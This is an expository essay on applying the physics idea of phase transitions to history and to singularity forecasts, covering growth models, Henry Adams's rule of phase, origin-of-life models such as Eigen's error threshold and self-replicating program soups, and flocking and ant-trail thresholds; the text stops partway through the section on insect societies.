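# Repeated phase transitions in history and their use in forecasting a singularity

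## What it means to call a historical change a phase transition

Several writers on long-run history, among them physicists, economists and futurists, divide the past into long, fairly stable periods with short upheavals between them. These upheavals include the origin of life, the appearance of animals, and the human adoption of tools, farming and industry. Some of these writers borrow a term from physics and call the upheavals phase transitions. They observe that the gaps between upheavals have shrunk and conclude that another, which they usually call "the singularity", is close.

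The Russian physicist Alexander Panov lists twenty turning points from the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, to modern history, with the phases between them growing shorter. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) print the list under the title "Biological Phase Transitions" and fit a curve to the rate at which the turning points occur. The curve goes to infinity in 2027. Whether that date matters depends first on what "phase transition", a term borrowed from physics, means when applied to history.

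### Phase transitions in physics

A phase is a distinct state of matter. Ice, liquid water and steam are three phases of the same substance. A phase transition happens when a condition such as temperature or pressure passes a critical value and the material as a whole changes to a different state. In physics, the control parameter is the condition being varied, and the order parameter is the quantity that shows which state the material is in.

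When a pan of water cools at ordinary pressure, its density barely changes until the temperature reaches 0 °C, where the density drops by about 8 percent as the water turns to ice. Temperature is the control parameter, and density can serve as the order parameter. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, calls a transition with this kind of jump first-order. The density jumps as a function of temperature, but the change can still take a long time, because water gives off heat as it freezes and a pond may need a week of frost to lose that heat.

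Some phase transitions happen without a sudden jump, as when heated iron loses its magnetisation. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet, and neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Heat disrupts this alignment, so the iron's overall magnetisation shrinks as it warms and reaches zero at about 770 °C, its Curie temperature. Physicists class this transition as continuous, even though the iron is in a qualitatively different state on either side of that temperature.

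In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) examined eleven cases, from magnets and epidemics to lakes and energy systems, and found that a threshold, a sudden change and irreversibility usually don't all occur together. People who apply the term "phase transition" in other fields tend to expect all three. Freezing is abrupt but fully reversible, and the magnet has a sharp critical point but no jump. The word "critical" also means different things in different fields. In physics, a critical point marks a continuous transition, while climate and ecosystem researchers use "critical transition" for an abrupt one.

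Whether a jump appears also depends on what the observer holds fixed. *Discontinuous Percolation Transitions in Epidemic Processes, Surface Depinning in Random Media* (2012) gives the example of heating water. At constant pressure, the density falls suddenly at the boiling point. But in a sealed vessel of fixed volume, a growing share of the water turns to vapour as the temperature rises, without any jump.

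Kadanoff points out that, strictly, no finite object can undergo a phase transition, because the equations for a finite number of particles are smooth. In a simulated magnet with few atoms, the magnetisation passes gradually from one direction to the other as the experimenter reverses an external field. With more atoms, the change is steeper, but only an infinite magnet would show a true jump. A kettle holds so many molecules that nobody could distinguish its transition from a true jump. A band of foragers or a city has far fewer parts, so even a genuine transition there may look gradual, and a gradual record does not by itself refute the claim that one occurred.

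The concept does apply to people in some cases. In the simplest epidemic models, the control parameter is the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The disease dies out if this number is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. The change is continuous. In the model where people recover without gaining immunity, a reproduction number of 1.01 leaves about 1 percent of the population infected at any time, and 1.1 leaves about 9 percent.

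Thresholds in social behaviour have proved harder to identify. Researchers in the United States looked for the share of black residents at which white families left a neighbourhood. Krueger and colleagues report that early studies found no universal figure, and that later ones found thresholds that differed between cities and varied with racial attitudes, which changed over time. Those studies used modern records of individual neighbourhoods, and nobody has comparable records for the first farmers. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) pairs discontinuous social transitions with revolutions and continuous ones with evolutions, but it is labelling two outcomes of a model and does not identify a critical value for any actual revolution.

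### Four claims under one name

Panov's list has no control parameter, and Bellina and colleagues write that they know of no specific mechanism behind its entries. Many other claims about phase transitions in history also lack both. Such a claim usually means one of four weaker things.

Calling a historical change a phase transition can mean that some condition crossed a critical threshold, for instance that people came to live densely enough for new skills to survive the death of their inventors. It can also mean that a measured quantity departed from its earlier trend by much more than it usually varied, which forecasters call a discontinuity. The term can also refer to a permanent change in the growth rate, or to the appearance of a new kind of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies.

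None of these implies the others. For example, a valley of farming villages could cross a critical threshold without any visible change in its yearly harvest records. If the villages grew slightly denser, the reproduction number of a mild infection might rise from 0.99 to 1.01, and the infection would then persist instead of dying out.

Suppose instead that the villagers drain a marsh and double their fields in a single year. The harvest doubles, far outside its normal variation, then grows at the same pace as before. Or suppose that they select slightly better seed in each generation, so that growth rises gradually over three centuries from 0.1 percent a year to 0.2 percent. The harvest's doubling time falls from about 700 years to about 350, but no one can identify a year when the change happened. Or suppose that the villages set up a common granary under a council and become a small state,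 which harvests exactly as much as the separate villages did.

Evidence for one of the four is therefore not evidence for the rest. For example, archaeological evidence that states appeared does not show that output grew faster, nor does a kink in output show that there was a threshold.

Whether a change is "sudden" depends on the timescale. Panov's series includes the Cambrian explosion, in which many groups of animals first appear in the fossil record, and dates it to between 590 and 510 million years ago. Those 80 million years are longer than the time since the dinosaurs went extinct, but they are only 2 percent of the history of life, so the event looks like a step on a chart of that history.

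Anyone who claims that a change was sudden needs to say what it was sudden compared with. Biologists face the same problem with changes they can observe directly. Shallow lakes seem to flip between a clear state and a murky one, but Krueger and colleagues cite work in which, over several years, the algae rise in line with the nutrients, without a flip.

### Growth that runs to infinity

Many forecasts of a singularity depend on a particular kind of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when the time it takes to double stays the same. With a doubling time of 1,000 years, it reaches four times its starting size after 2,000 years and about a million times after 20,000, but it remains finite at every date.

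Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size already reached. Suppose that the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. After ten doublings, the quantity is about a thousand times its original size and less than two years remain. After twenty, it is about a million times its original size and less than 17 hours remain.

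In symbols, exponential growth follows dy/dt = s·y, where y is the quantity and s is a constant growth rate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the more general equation

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B).

If B is zero, this is exponential growth again. If B is greater than zero, the growth rate is s·y^B, which rises as y rises, and the solution is

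y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B).

As the time t approaches the date t_c, the bracket shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. The doubling example is the case B = 1, where y is proportional to 1/(t_c − t) and doubles each time the remaining time halves. The usual economic argument for a positive B is that people copy one another's inventions. A larger population has more inventors, so its techniques improve faster and it can feed even more people.

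The curve an analyst expects growth to follow affects which changes count as transitions. Roodman plots world product, the total output of all human economies in a year, against the number of years remaining until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales. A hyperbola that ends in 2050 becomes a straight line on such a chart. World product stays so close to that line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the standard examples of a broken trend, appear only as "gentle undulations". An analyst who expects steady exponential growth would see both as large breaks.

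### Two meanings of "singularity"

The date t_c is a finite-time singularity, which is a property of the formula. In a passage that appears in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for his chart of accelerating milestones, correctly explains that the mathematical term means the value exceeds every finite limit but never reaches infinity.

A small change to a model can remove such a singularity. Bellina and colleagues use a model in which new things arise from combinations of old ones. It reaches infinity at a finite date if time is continuous, but if time advances in steps, it still grows explosively while staying finite at every date. They consider the stepwise version more faithful to real systems. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted an equation to world population that became infinite on 13 November 2026. That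 date passed, and the population remained finite.

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, defines the technological singularity as a hypothetical future time when AI or other technologies make progress extremely fast and the world changes radically as a result. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 of an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable. The idea has since split into at least nine overlapping versions, according to a count by the researcher Anders Sandberg cited in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

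An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong gives a coarser division into three schools. By "singularity", Kurzweil's followers mean accelerating change, Vinge's mean an event horizon past which nobody can predict, and those of the statistician I. J. Good mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Only the accelerating change school depends on the past having accelerated. Machines could improve machines even if farming and industry had never broken any trend. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists one version with no acceleration and another in which the singularity is just the steepest part of an S-shaped curve.

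People disagree about what it means that the formula gives an infinite value at a particular date. Some take it as proof that growth must slow down before then. Others, particularly in Big History, which treats the cosmic, biological and human past as one story, take it as a sign of a transition. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the singularity as a critical threshold similar to a phase transition rather than a literal infinity.

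In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette try to connect historical change to phase transitions more exactly. They find that population and economic output both point to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, which they interpret as an abrupt change of regime. Population growth had already peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date. They attribute the early peak to friction and to finite-size effects, which also keep a small magnet from showing a sharp jump. This explanation is possible, but it makes the forecast hard to refute because it counts an ordinary slowdown in growth as the start of the transition, when the slowdown could equally mean that the formula had stopped working.

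### Adams and Meyer

The American historian Henry Adams had already compared history to phases of matter in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He took the idea from the chemist Willard Gibbs, whose rule of phases describes how ice, water and vapour can exist together, though Adams admitted that Gibbs meant something different by "phase". Adams treated human thought as a substance that passes through critical points as water does. He replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, and kept volume.

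He could not measure attraction, so he worked from dates. One change seemed beyond dispute to him, the turn from religious to mechanical thinking in the age of Galileo and Descartes. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He then assumed a law of squares, under which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and he applied the same law in reverse to the length of the phases:

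| Phase | Calculation | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300 squared | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | starting assumption | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | square root of 300 | about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | square root of 17.5 | about 4 years | 1921 |

Adams wrote that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, the last phase would end in about 2025. He guessed that either a long stationary period or human control of nature on a cosmic scale would follow.

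Adams's arithmetic is flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the 300-year period is measured in years, the Electric Phase lasts about 17 years. If it is measured as three centuries, the phase lasts 1.73 centuries and ends in 2073. If it is measured as 3,600 months, the phase lasts 60 months and ends in 1905. The rule also gives no end point, because repeated square roots approach 1. The four-year Ethereal Phase should be followed by a phase of two years, then one of about 17 months, and then an endless series that each last slightly more than a year. Adams could date the end of thought to 1921 only because he allowed no phase after the Ethereal.

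Adams's starting point was also imprecise. He acknowledged that historians' dates for the great change of thought vary by two hundred years or more, which is most of the length of the phase he based on it. But he said that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left the real work to physicists.

François Meyer, a French scholar, proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947. For human history he relied on four upswings in development, whose dates Roodman reports as 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The intervals between them are roughly 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If the series continued at that rate, another upswing would come around 2010 and all later ones before about 2200.

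This has an advantage over Adams's rule because a ratio of two intervals is the same in years or in months. But it rests on three intervals, and their lengths depend on the choice of dates. Meyer's explanation for the pattern drew on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a result about subatomic particles. Roodman dismisses the explanation as pseudoscience.

Adams and Meyer both relied on three premises, as do later forecasts of this type. First, the breaks must be real. The chemical, fossil, archaeological or economic record must show a change in at least one of the four senses, and the change must not disappear when the data are plotted differently. Second, the breaks must be of the same kind, or the gap between the first cells and the first animals has no bearing on the gap between farming and steam. Third, their spacing or size must follow a rule that continues to hold. This premise can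 fail even when the other two are true. For example, ice melts at 0 °C and water boils at 100 °C. Both are real, first-order transitions, but the gap between them gives no reason to expect a third at 200 °C.

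## The origin of self-replicating molecules

Panov's list begins with the origin of life, which is more plausibly a phase transition in the physicist's sense than most of his other entries. At some point a replicator appeared, meaning something that causes copies of itself to form and passes its variations on to them. In some theoretical models of this step, the system changes state when a control parameter crosses a critical value.

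Evidence of how self-replicating molecules originated is scarce. According to *The Cosmic Zoo*, the Earth was sterile about 4.5 billion years ago, just after the collision that probably formed the Moon. Life was definitely present 3.5 billion years ago and may have been widespread 3.8 billion years ago. *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life* (Pascal, Pross and Sutherland, 2013) points out that the earliest living things consisted of unstable organic molecules and are unlikely to have left fossils. The case for a phase transition therefore rests on mathematics, laboratory chemistry and computer simulation.

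### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information a molecule can preserve if its copies contain mistakes. Campos and Fontanari describe a simple version of his model in *Finite-size scaling of the error threshold transition in finite populations*. The model has a large population of chain molecules, each L units long. One sequence, the master, reproduces s times as fast as the others. Each unit of a new copy is correct with probability q, so the whole copy is correct with probability q^L.

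While the master is rare, its share of the population changes by a factor of s·q^L in each generation. A mutant could in principle mutate back into the master, but in a long chain this happens so seldom that the model ignores it. The master therefore persists only if

s·q^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives ln(s) + L·ln(q) > 0. Since q is less than 1, ln(q) is negative, and the condition becomes L < ln(s)/(−ln(q)). For small error rates, −ln(q) almost equals 1 − q, so the limit is approximately

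L < ln(s)/(1 − q).

Suppose the master sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its rivals and 1 percent of copied units are wrong. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, and dividing it by the error rate gives a maximum length of about 230 units. Reproducing 100 times as fast raises the limit only to about 460 units, because the limit is proportional to the logarithm of the speed advantage. With the original tenfold advantage, cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises the limit to about 2,300 units.

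The same assumptions give the master's eventual share of the population. If its current share is x, it produces a fraction s·x/(s·x + 1 − x) of all new molecules, and q^L of those are perfect. The share stops changing when s·q^L = s·x + 1 − x, which gives x = (s·q^L − 1)/(s − 1). With s = 10 and a 1 percent error rate:

| Length | Perfect copies | Growth factor while rare | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
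| 100 | 36.6% | 3.66 | 30% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.34 | 4% |
| 220 | 11.0% | 1.10 | 1% |
| 240 | 9.0% | 0.90 | none |

The control parameter is the length of the molecule or, equivalently, the accuracy of copying. If the order parameter is the master's share of the population, the transition is continuous, because the share falls smoothly to zero, as the magnetisation of heated iron does. But Campos and Fontanari class the transition as first-order, and the make-up of the whole population does change abruptly at the limit, from the master and its close relatives to an equal mix of all possible sequences. If there are two kinds of unit, a typical molecule in that mix differs from the master at half its positions.

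A true transition of this kind requires infinitely long molecules in an infinite population. In a finite population, chance eventually removes the master however accurate the copying is, so Campos and Fontanari calculated how long it lasts. The master disappears within a few generations if the accuracy is well below the critical value, but its expected survival time grows exponentially with the population size, N, if the accuracy is well above that value. The change between these two behaviours is blurred over a range of accuracies whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the range is a tenth as wide for 10,000 molecules as for 100.

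Researchers disagree about how far the threshold moves in small populations. *A Finite Population Model of Molecular Evolution* (2012) cites two estimates of the shift, one proportional to 1/√N and the other to 1/N, where N is the population size. The assumptions about mutants matter more. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* criticises the simple model because none of its mutants is lethal, and notes that other assumptions can move or remove the threshold.

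Eigen's threshold is the point at which an existing replicator loses its sequence. It doesn't explain how the replicator arose, and it makes the origin of life harder to explain. More accurate copying requires better molecular machinery, such as proteins, but a molecule that encodes this machinery must be longer than inaccurate copying can preserve. *Hypercycle* calls this vicious circle Eigen's paradox.

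### RNA that copies RNA

One proposed solution is RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit called nucleotides. RNA stores a sequence and can also fold into a ribozyme, a molecule that speeds up chemical reactions as protein enzymes do. In the "RNA world" hypothesis, a ribozyme that could copy RNA arose among random chains and began to copy itself. This would have required no protein, so the first replicator could have been short. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a maximum length of about 100 nucleotides at a 1 percent error rate, which corresponds to a smaller reproductive advantage than the tenfold one above. A gene of that length could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids, but some ribozymes are shorter than 100 nucleotides.

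The RNA-copying ribozymes that researchers had developed over the previous decades were about 150 to 300 nucleotides long, and they could not make either of the two strands that a full cycle of self-copying requires. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller one. They started with about 12 trillion random sequences and selected those that could extend an RNA chain. After 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, they had a 45-nucleotide ribozyme, which they named QT45.

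To copy itself, a ribozyme must first build a complementary strand and then use that strand as a template for a new copy. The ribozyme QT45 can do both, in slightly alkaline ice and from ready-made blocks of three nucleotides, but each step yields only about 0.2 percent in 72 days. The team ran the two steps separately. For the second, they had to add a ready-made piece of six nucleotides, because the ribozyme otherwise sticks to its own template and stops the copying.

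QT45 copies each nucleotide of its complementary strand with 94.1 percent accuracy. By Eigen's formula, a 45-unit molecule with this accuracy would have to reproduce about 15 times as fast as its rivals. Gianni and colleagues modelled the population using measured mutant activities instead of a single value of s, and found that working variants would make up less than 0.5 percent of it. At 97.4 percent accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, they would make up about 12 percent. A molecule this short therefore looks able to overcome the obstacle in Eigen's paradox, although QT45 has not done so. *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues, 2026) notes that no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

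### Autocatalytic sets

The first replicator may have been a group of molecules rather than a single molecule. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that life began with molecules that catalysed, or sped up, one another's formation. The group would reproduce even though no member copied itself.

Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, give two conditions for an autocatalytic set. Every reaction in the set must have a catalyst that takes part in the set. The set's reactions must also be able to build all their ingredients and catalysts from "food", simple molecules that the surroundings supply.

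They study these sets with strings of 0s and 1s in place of molecules. Two strings can join into one, a string can split in two, and they choose at random which strings catalyse which reactions. In one example, every string of one or two digits is food. The strings 10 and 0 join to make 100, with 01100 as the catalyst. The strings 01 and 100 join to make 01100, with 0 as the catalyst. The second reaction uses the product of the first and makes the catalyst that the first needs.

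Kauffman expected a threshold because the number of possible reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. Two shorter strings can join in four ways to form a given five-digit string, and in nine ways to form a given ten-digit string. If each molecule has a fixed small chance of catalysing each reaction, a chemistry with longer molecules has more catalysed reactions per molecule. At some point these reactions link up into a self-sustaining network. *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) adds the mathematical reason that an extra catalyst can complete an autocatalytic set but never break one.

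The chemist Shneior Lifson objected that Kauffman's original version required catalysis to increase exponentially with the size of the system, which is chemically implausible. According to *Origins of Life* (2017), later work weakened this objection by showing that a linear increase is enough. In the string model, Hordijk and colleagues found that autocatalytic sets become likely once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average, for strings of up to at least 20 digits.

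Kauffman and Roli (2025), in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?*, call the appearance of autocatalytic sets a first-order phase transition. An earlier paper, *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), describes the new set as a "giant component" that links a large part of the chemistry at once. Kauffman's own work with Hordijk and Steel does not support that description. At the level of catalysis where half of their random chemistries contained an autocatalytic set, even the largest set in a chemistry included only about 15 percent of the reactions when the strings were short, and about 6 percent when they were 16 digits long.

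The probability that a randomly drawn chemistry contains an autocatalytic set rises steeply at the threshold. On the early Earth, the laws of chemistry fixed which molecules catalysed which reactions. The variety of molecules could still increase, so it is the more plausible control parameter in Kauffman's theory.

To work in practice, an autocatalytic set must also withstand side reactions and dilution. In *The Implausibility of Metabolic Cycles on the Prebiotic Earth*, Orgel (2008) knew of only one enzyme-free reaction sequence that at all resembled a metabolic cycle, the formose reaction, which turns formaldehyde into a complicated mixture that includes sugars. Chemists have since had more success with RNA. *Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* describes two ribozymes that make each other, and a self-assembling set of up to 16 RNA molecules, but in both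 cases the experimenters supplied the RNA pieces.

*Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism* (Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues, 2020) reports autocatalytic sets in the metabolism of modern microbes but acknowledges that evidence that they played a role before life is lacking. Microbes have had billions of years to acquire such networks, so the finding fits Kauffman's account but does not show that the networks came first.

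### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Because the early Earth can't be rerun, researchers can instead build an artificial system and watch whether replicators arise in it. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. The programs used an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as to move a pointer, add one to a byte or copy a byte.

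In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-byte string, ran it and split the result back in half. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a running program could overwrite itself and its partner. There was also a little random mutation. The researchers set no goal and used no fitness function, so nothing scored or rewarded programs. They also never added or removed programs.

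To detect a takeover, they devised a measure called high-order entropy. It is the Shannon entropy of the soup's byte frequencies minus the soup's compressed size, both in bits per byte of the original soup. Random bytes barely compress, so the measure is near zero. If copies of one program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the Shannon entropy is 6 bits per byte but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 6. Because high-order entropy rises in a takeover, it works as an order parameter.

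In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, this measure jumped within 16,000 epochs as replicators took over. The researchers then varied the set-up to find out why. When they stopped the runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 had made the transition, so the random starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. Turning off mutation made little difference, and with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the runs still made the transition. When the researchers planted a single hand-written replicator in fresh soups, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 percent of cases.

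*The origin of life is a spatially localized stochastic transition* (Wu and Higgs, 2012) proposes that life began at an unpredictable time while conditions stayed the same. Its model of RNA chemistry has two stable states, one where RNA forms slowly and one where RNA speeds up its own production. A chance concentration of a few molecules in one place can tip the system from the first state into the second. Similarly, supercooled water can remain liquid below 0 °C until a small crystal happens to form, and then it freezes quickly.

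The programming language made a large difference. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, no replicators arose even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but no replicators arose there either. Replicators planted in these soups often took over, so SUBLEQ could sustain replication once it had started.

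High-order entropy detects a replicator only after it has spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, tested programs directly by running them with random partners and checking whether they still copied themselves after five rounds. In the ordinary soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of about 5 million tested programs. Random sampling took 29 million when bytes were drawn completely at random, but only 450,000 when instructions were drawn half of the time.

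A random search with suitable ingredients found replicators faster than programs modifying one another did. This undermines the 2024 work's conclusion that replicators arose mainly through such modification. Replicators still needed interaction between programs to spread, and the sudden jump in the 2024 results measures that spread.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when programs also have something useful to do. They divided 2^19 random 32-byte programs for the Z80 microprocessor among 32 regions, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated its region's polynomial correctly became up to about three times as likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

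Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both calculate and replicate. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for calculation. As they spread, they wiped out programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell. A second type later displaced them. It copied itself with the Z80's block-copy instruction, which took only a few bytes and left room for calculation. This displacement also happened without any tasks, but more slowly.

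Solving the harder polynomials depended on solving easier tasks first. Regions that occasionally exchanged programs could build on one another's solutions to those tasks, while completely isolated regions never got past linear functions. So even in a system designed to produce replicators, other takeovers followed the first, and useful abilities came later.

### From the models to the early Earth

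A sharp transition in a model could mean that the real one was fast, but only in a limited sense, because the speed depends on which replicators can meet. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that when any program in a soup can meet any other, a replicator takes over half of the soup in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. When programs meet only their neighbours on a flat grid, it is proportional to the square root of the size, which is much larger for a big soup. Molecules in separate ponds might spread more slowly still.

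Exponential growth could have made the takeover by replicators quick by geological standards. If nothing limited it, a replicator that doubled once a century would go from one molecule to about 10^30 in 10,000 years. The wait for the first replicator could have been thousands of times longer, so a quick takeover doesn't show how long the whole process took.

We can learn even less from the models about how likely life was to arise. The 40 percent figure is for one language run for a particular number of epochs, and SUBLEQ produced no replicators. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports a similar search in Avida, a system for studying digital evolution, that found 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions. The paper notes that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "copy the whole sequence". Nobody knows which of these artificial systems,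 if any, is closest to the chemistry of the early Earth.

Life took at most a billion years to appear on Earth, and perhaps less than 700 million. This is weak evidence that life arises easily, because it is a single case. *Getting Beyond the Toy Domain* also points out that even if life had arisen by accident only once in the universe, we would necessarily find ourselves on the planet where it happened.

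Life may have begun more than once. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, but *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) notes that this ancestor could have been the last survivor of several origins. The first successful form may have used up the resources a second would have needed, or independent forms may have converged on the same biochemistry. The planted replicators in the 2024 experiments usually failed, which shows how a system could produce many replicators but leave descendants of only one.

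### Gradual accounts

Many chemists reject the idea of a single jump from lifeless matter to life. Pascal and colleagues argue that life emerged through stages of partial "aliveness", with no clear boundary between living and non-living. They illustrate why a single jump is implausible with an RNA chain of 50 nucleotides, which has about 10^30 possible sequences. Trying them all in a billion years would mean making 40 trillion new ones every second.

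This calculation assumes that only one sequence would work. Gianni and colleagues found three unrelated RNA-copying ribozymes among about 12 trillion sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible. A first ribozyme may therefore have been much more likely to form than the calculation suggests, though the probability is still hard to estimate. A ribozyme is also much simpler than a cell, so the argument against a single jump to a complete organism still holds.

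Pascal and colleagues' alternative depends on what they call dynamic kinetic stability. Individual molecules may break down quickly, but a population of them can last if it reproduces faster than it decays. Each stage then survives long enough for the next improvement to occur. When two self-reproducing chemical systems compete for the same ingredients, the less efficient one dies out, so a form of natural selection can begin before there are cells or genes.

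A gradual process can still contain thresholds. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic* also relies on dynamic kinetic stability, and proposes that self-reproducing chemistry needs a minimum supply of energy. It compares this to a pan of liquid heated from below, which begins to circulate only when the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top.

The abrupt accounts have several stages. Kauffman and Roli suggest that life began with autocatalytic sets of small molecules, which later merged with sets of RNA and sets of peptides (short chains of amino acids). In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) starts with protocells, simple compartments that had a metabolism and could divide but had no genes. Replicators first lived inside them as parasites and later became useful partners. On this view, protocells reproduced by division before the first replicating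 molecule appeared.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which step to call the "origin of life", and calling that step a phase transition does not settle it. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats the origin of life as a phase transition in the full physical sense, but under the same theory, every beneficial mutation that spreads through a whole population is also a phase transition, though a smaller one. Panov's list uses a single date for the origin of life, 4 billion years ago. The evidence would allow a date several hundred million years earlier or later, and the first self-sustaining chemistry, the first replicating molecule and the first cell could have appeared at different times.

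## Swarms and insect societies

Organisms evolved after replicating molecules, and some came to live and move in groups. The word "swarm" conflates two claims about these groups. One is that a group of animals can switch abruptly from disorder to coordinated behaviour at a critical threshold, which researchers can look for in a laboratory. The other is that some solitary insects evolved into colonies that act as single units, a new kind of organisation. Most of the evidence for this second claim comes from comparing living species.

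### The Vicsek model

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues introduced the standard model of coordinated movement in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995). Particles start at random places in a square, facing in random directions. At each time step, every particle takes the average direction of all particles within 1 unit, itself included, and adds a random error. It then moves 0.03 units in its new direction. A particle that leaves the square on one side re-enters on the opposite side.

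The order parameter is the length of the average direction. With N particles that all move at speed v, it is

v_a = |v_1 + v_2 + … + v_N| / (N·v).

If every particle moves the same way, v_a is 1. If three out of four particles move north and the fourth moves south, it is 0.5. If many particles move in random directions, it is close to 0.

The control parameters are the particle density and the noise, η, the width of the range from which the errors are drawn. Vicsek and colleagues show three cases, each with 300 particles. In a square 25 units wide, with errors of at most 3 degrees either way, the particles formed small groups moving in different directions. In a square 7 units wide, with errors of up to 57 degrees either way, they moved almost at random. In a square 5 units wide, with errors again of at most 3 degrees, they all moved in the same direction, although the rule favours no direction.

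Higher density helps particles align because a particle with more neighbours averages over more errors, which partly cancel out. Movement also matters. If the particles stay in place, the model becomes a model of a flat magnet, and a theorem rules out lasting order across such a magnet when it is large. According to *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), moving particles can influence others far away, which makes order possible.

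At the density that Vicsek and colleagues studied most closely, order disappeared when the errors reached about 83 degrees in either direction. Just below this critical noise, η_c, they found that the alignment v_a was roughly proportional to (η_c − η)^0.45. By this formula, a flock 100 times closer to the critical noise still has about an eighth of the alignment, so v_a falls steeply near η_c but doesn't jump. They therefore classed the transition as continuous, like the loss of magnetism in heated iron.

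Other physicists disputed this. The 2009 paper reports a continuous transition even with 131,044 particles, but *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites work that likens the transition to a gas condensing into a liquid. In that account the transition shows hysteresis, meaning that order appears at one noise level as the noise falls and disappears at another as it rises. Physicists disagreed about the type of transition for more than a decade, even though they could rerun the model as often as they liked.

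### Foraging ants

Pharaoh's ants mark the way to food with a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants but soon evaporates. In a small colony, the trail may vanish before enough ants find and renew it. Madeleine Beekman, David Sumpter and Francis Ratnieks tested in 2001 whether this creates a threshold in colony size. According to *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations* (Myers, 2006), they placed a nest in a large plastic box with a sugar feeder 50 cm away, varied the number of ants, and counted the ants at the feeder at fixed intervals. They also ran trials without a feeder to measure how many ants would reach that spot by chance.

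Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025) report in *How many more is different?* that colonies of 600 or fewer ants did not forage along trails. Colonies above the threshold, with 700 or more ants, were likely but not certain to do so.

The experimenters explained the result with a model of x, the number of ants on the trail, in a colony of n ants. Ants join the trail at the rate (q + r·x)·(n − x), where q stands for chance discovery and r for the attraction of each ant already on it. Ants leave at the rate s·x/(s + x), which levels off near s because ants rarely lose a strong trail. Calvert and colleagues simplify the second rate to s. With the values they use as an illustration (q = 0.03, r = 0.002 and s = 2), the outcomes are:

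| Ants in the colony | Trail grows once it has more than | Ants on the lasting trail |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | never grows | none |
| 50 | 11 ants | 26 |
| 60 | 3 ants | 44 |
| 75 | grows from any start | 63 |

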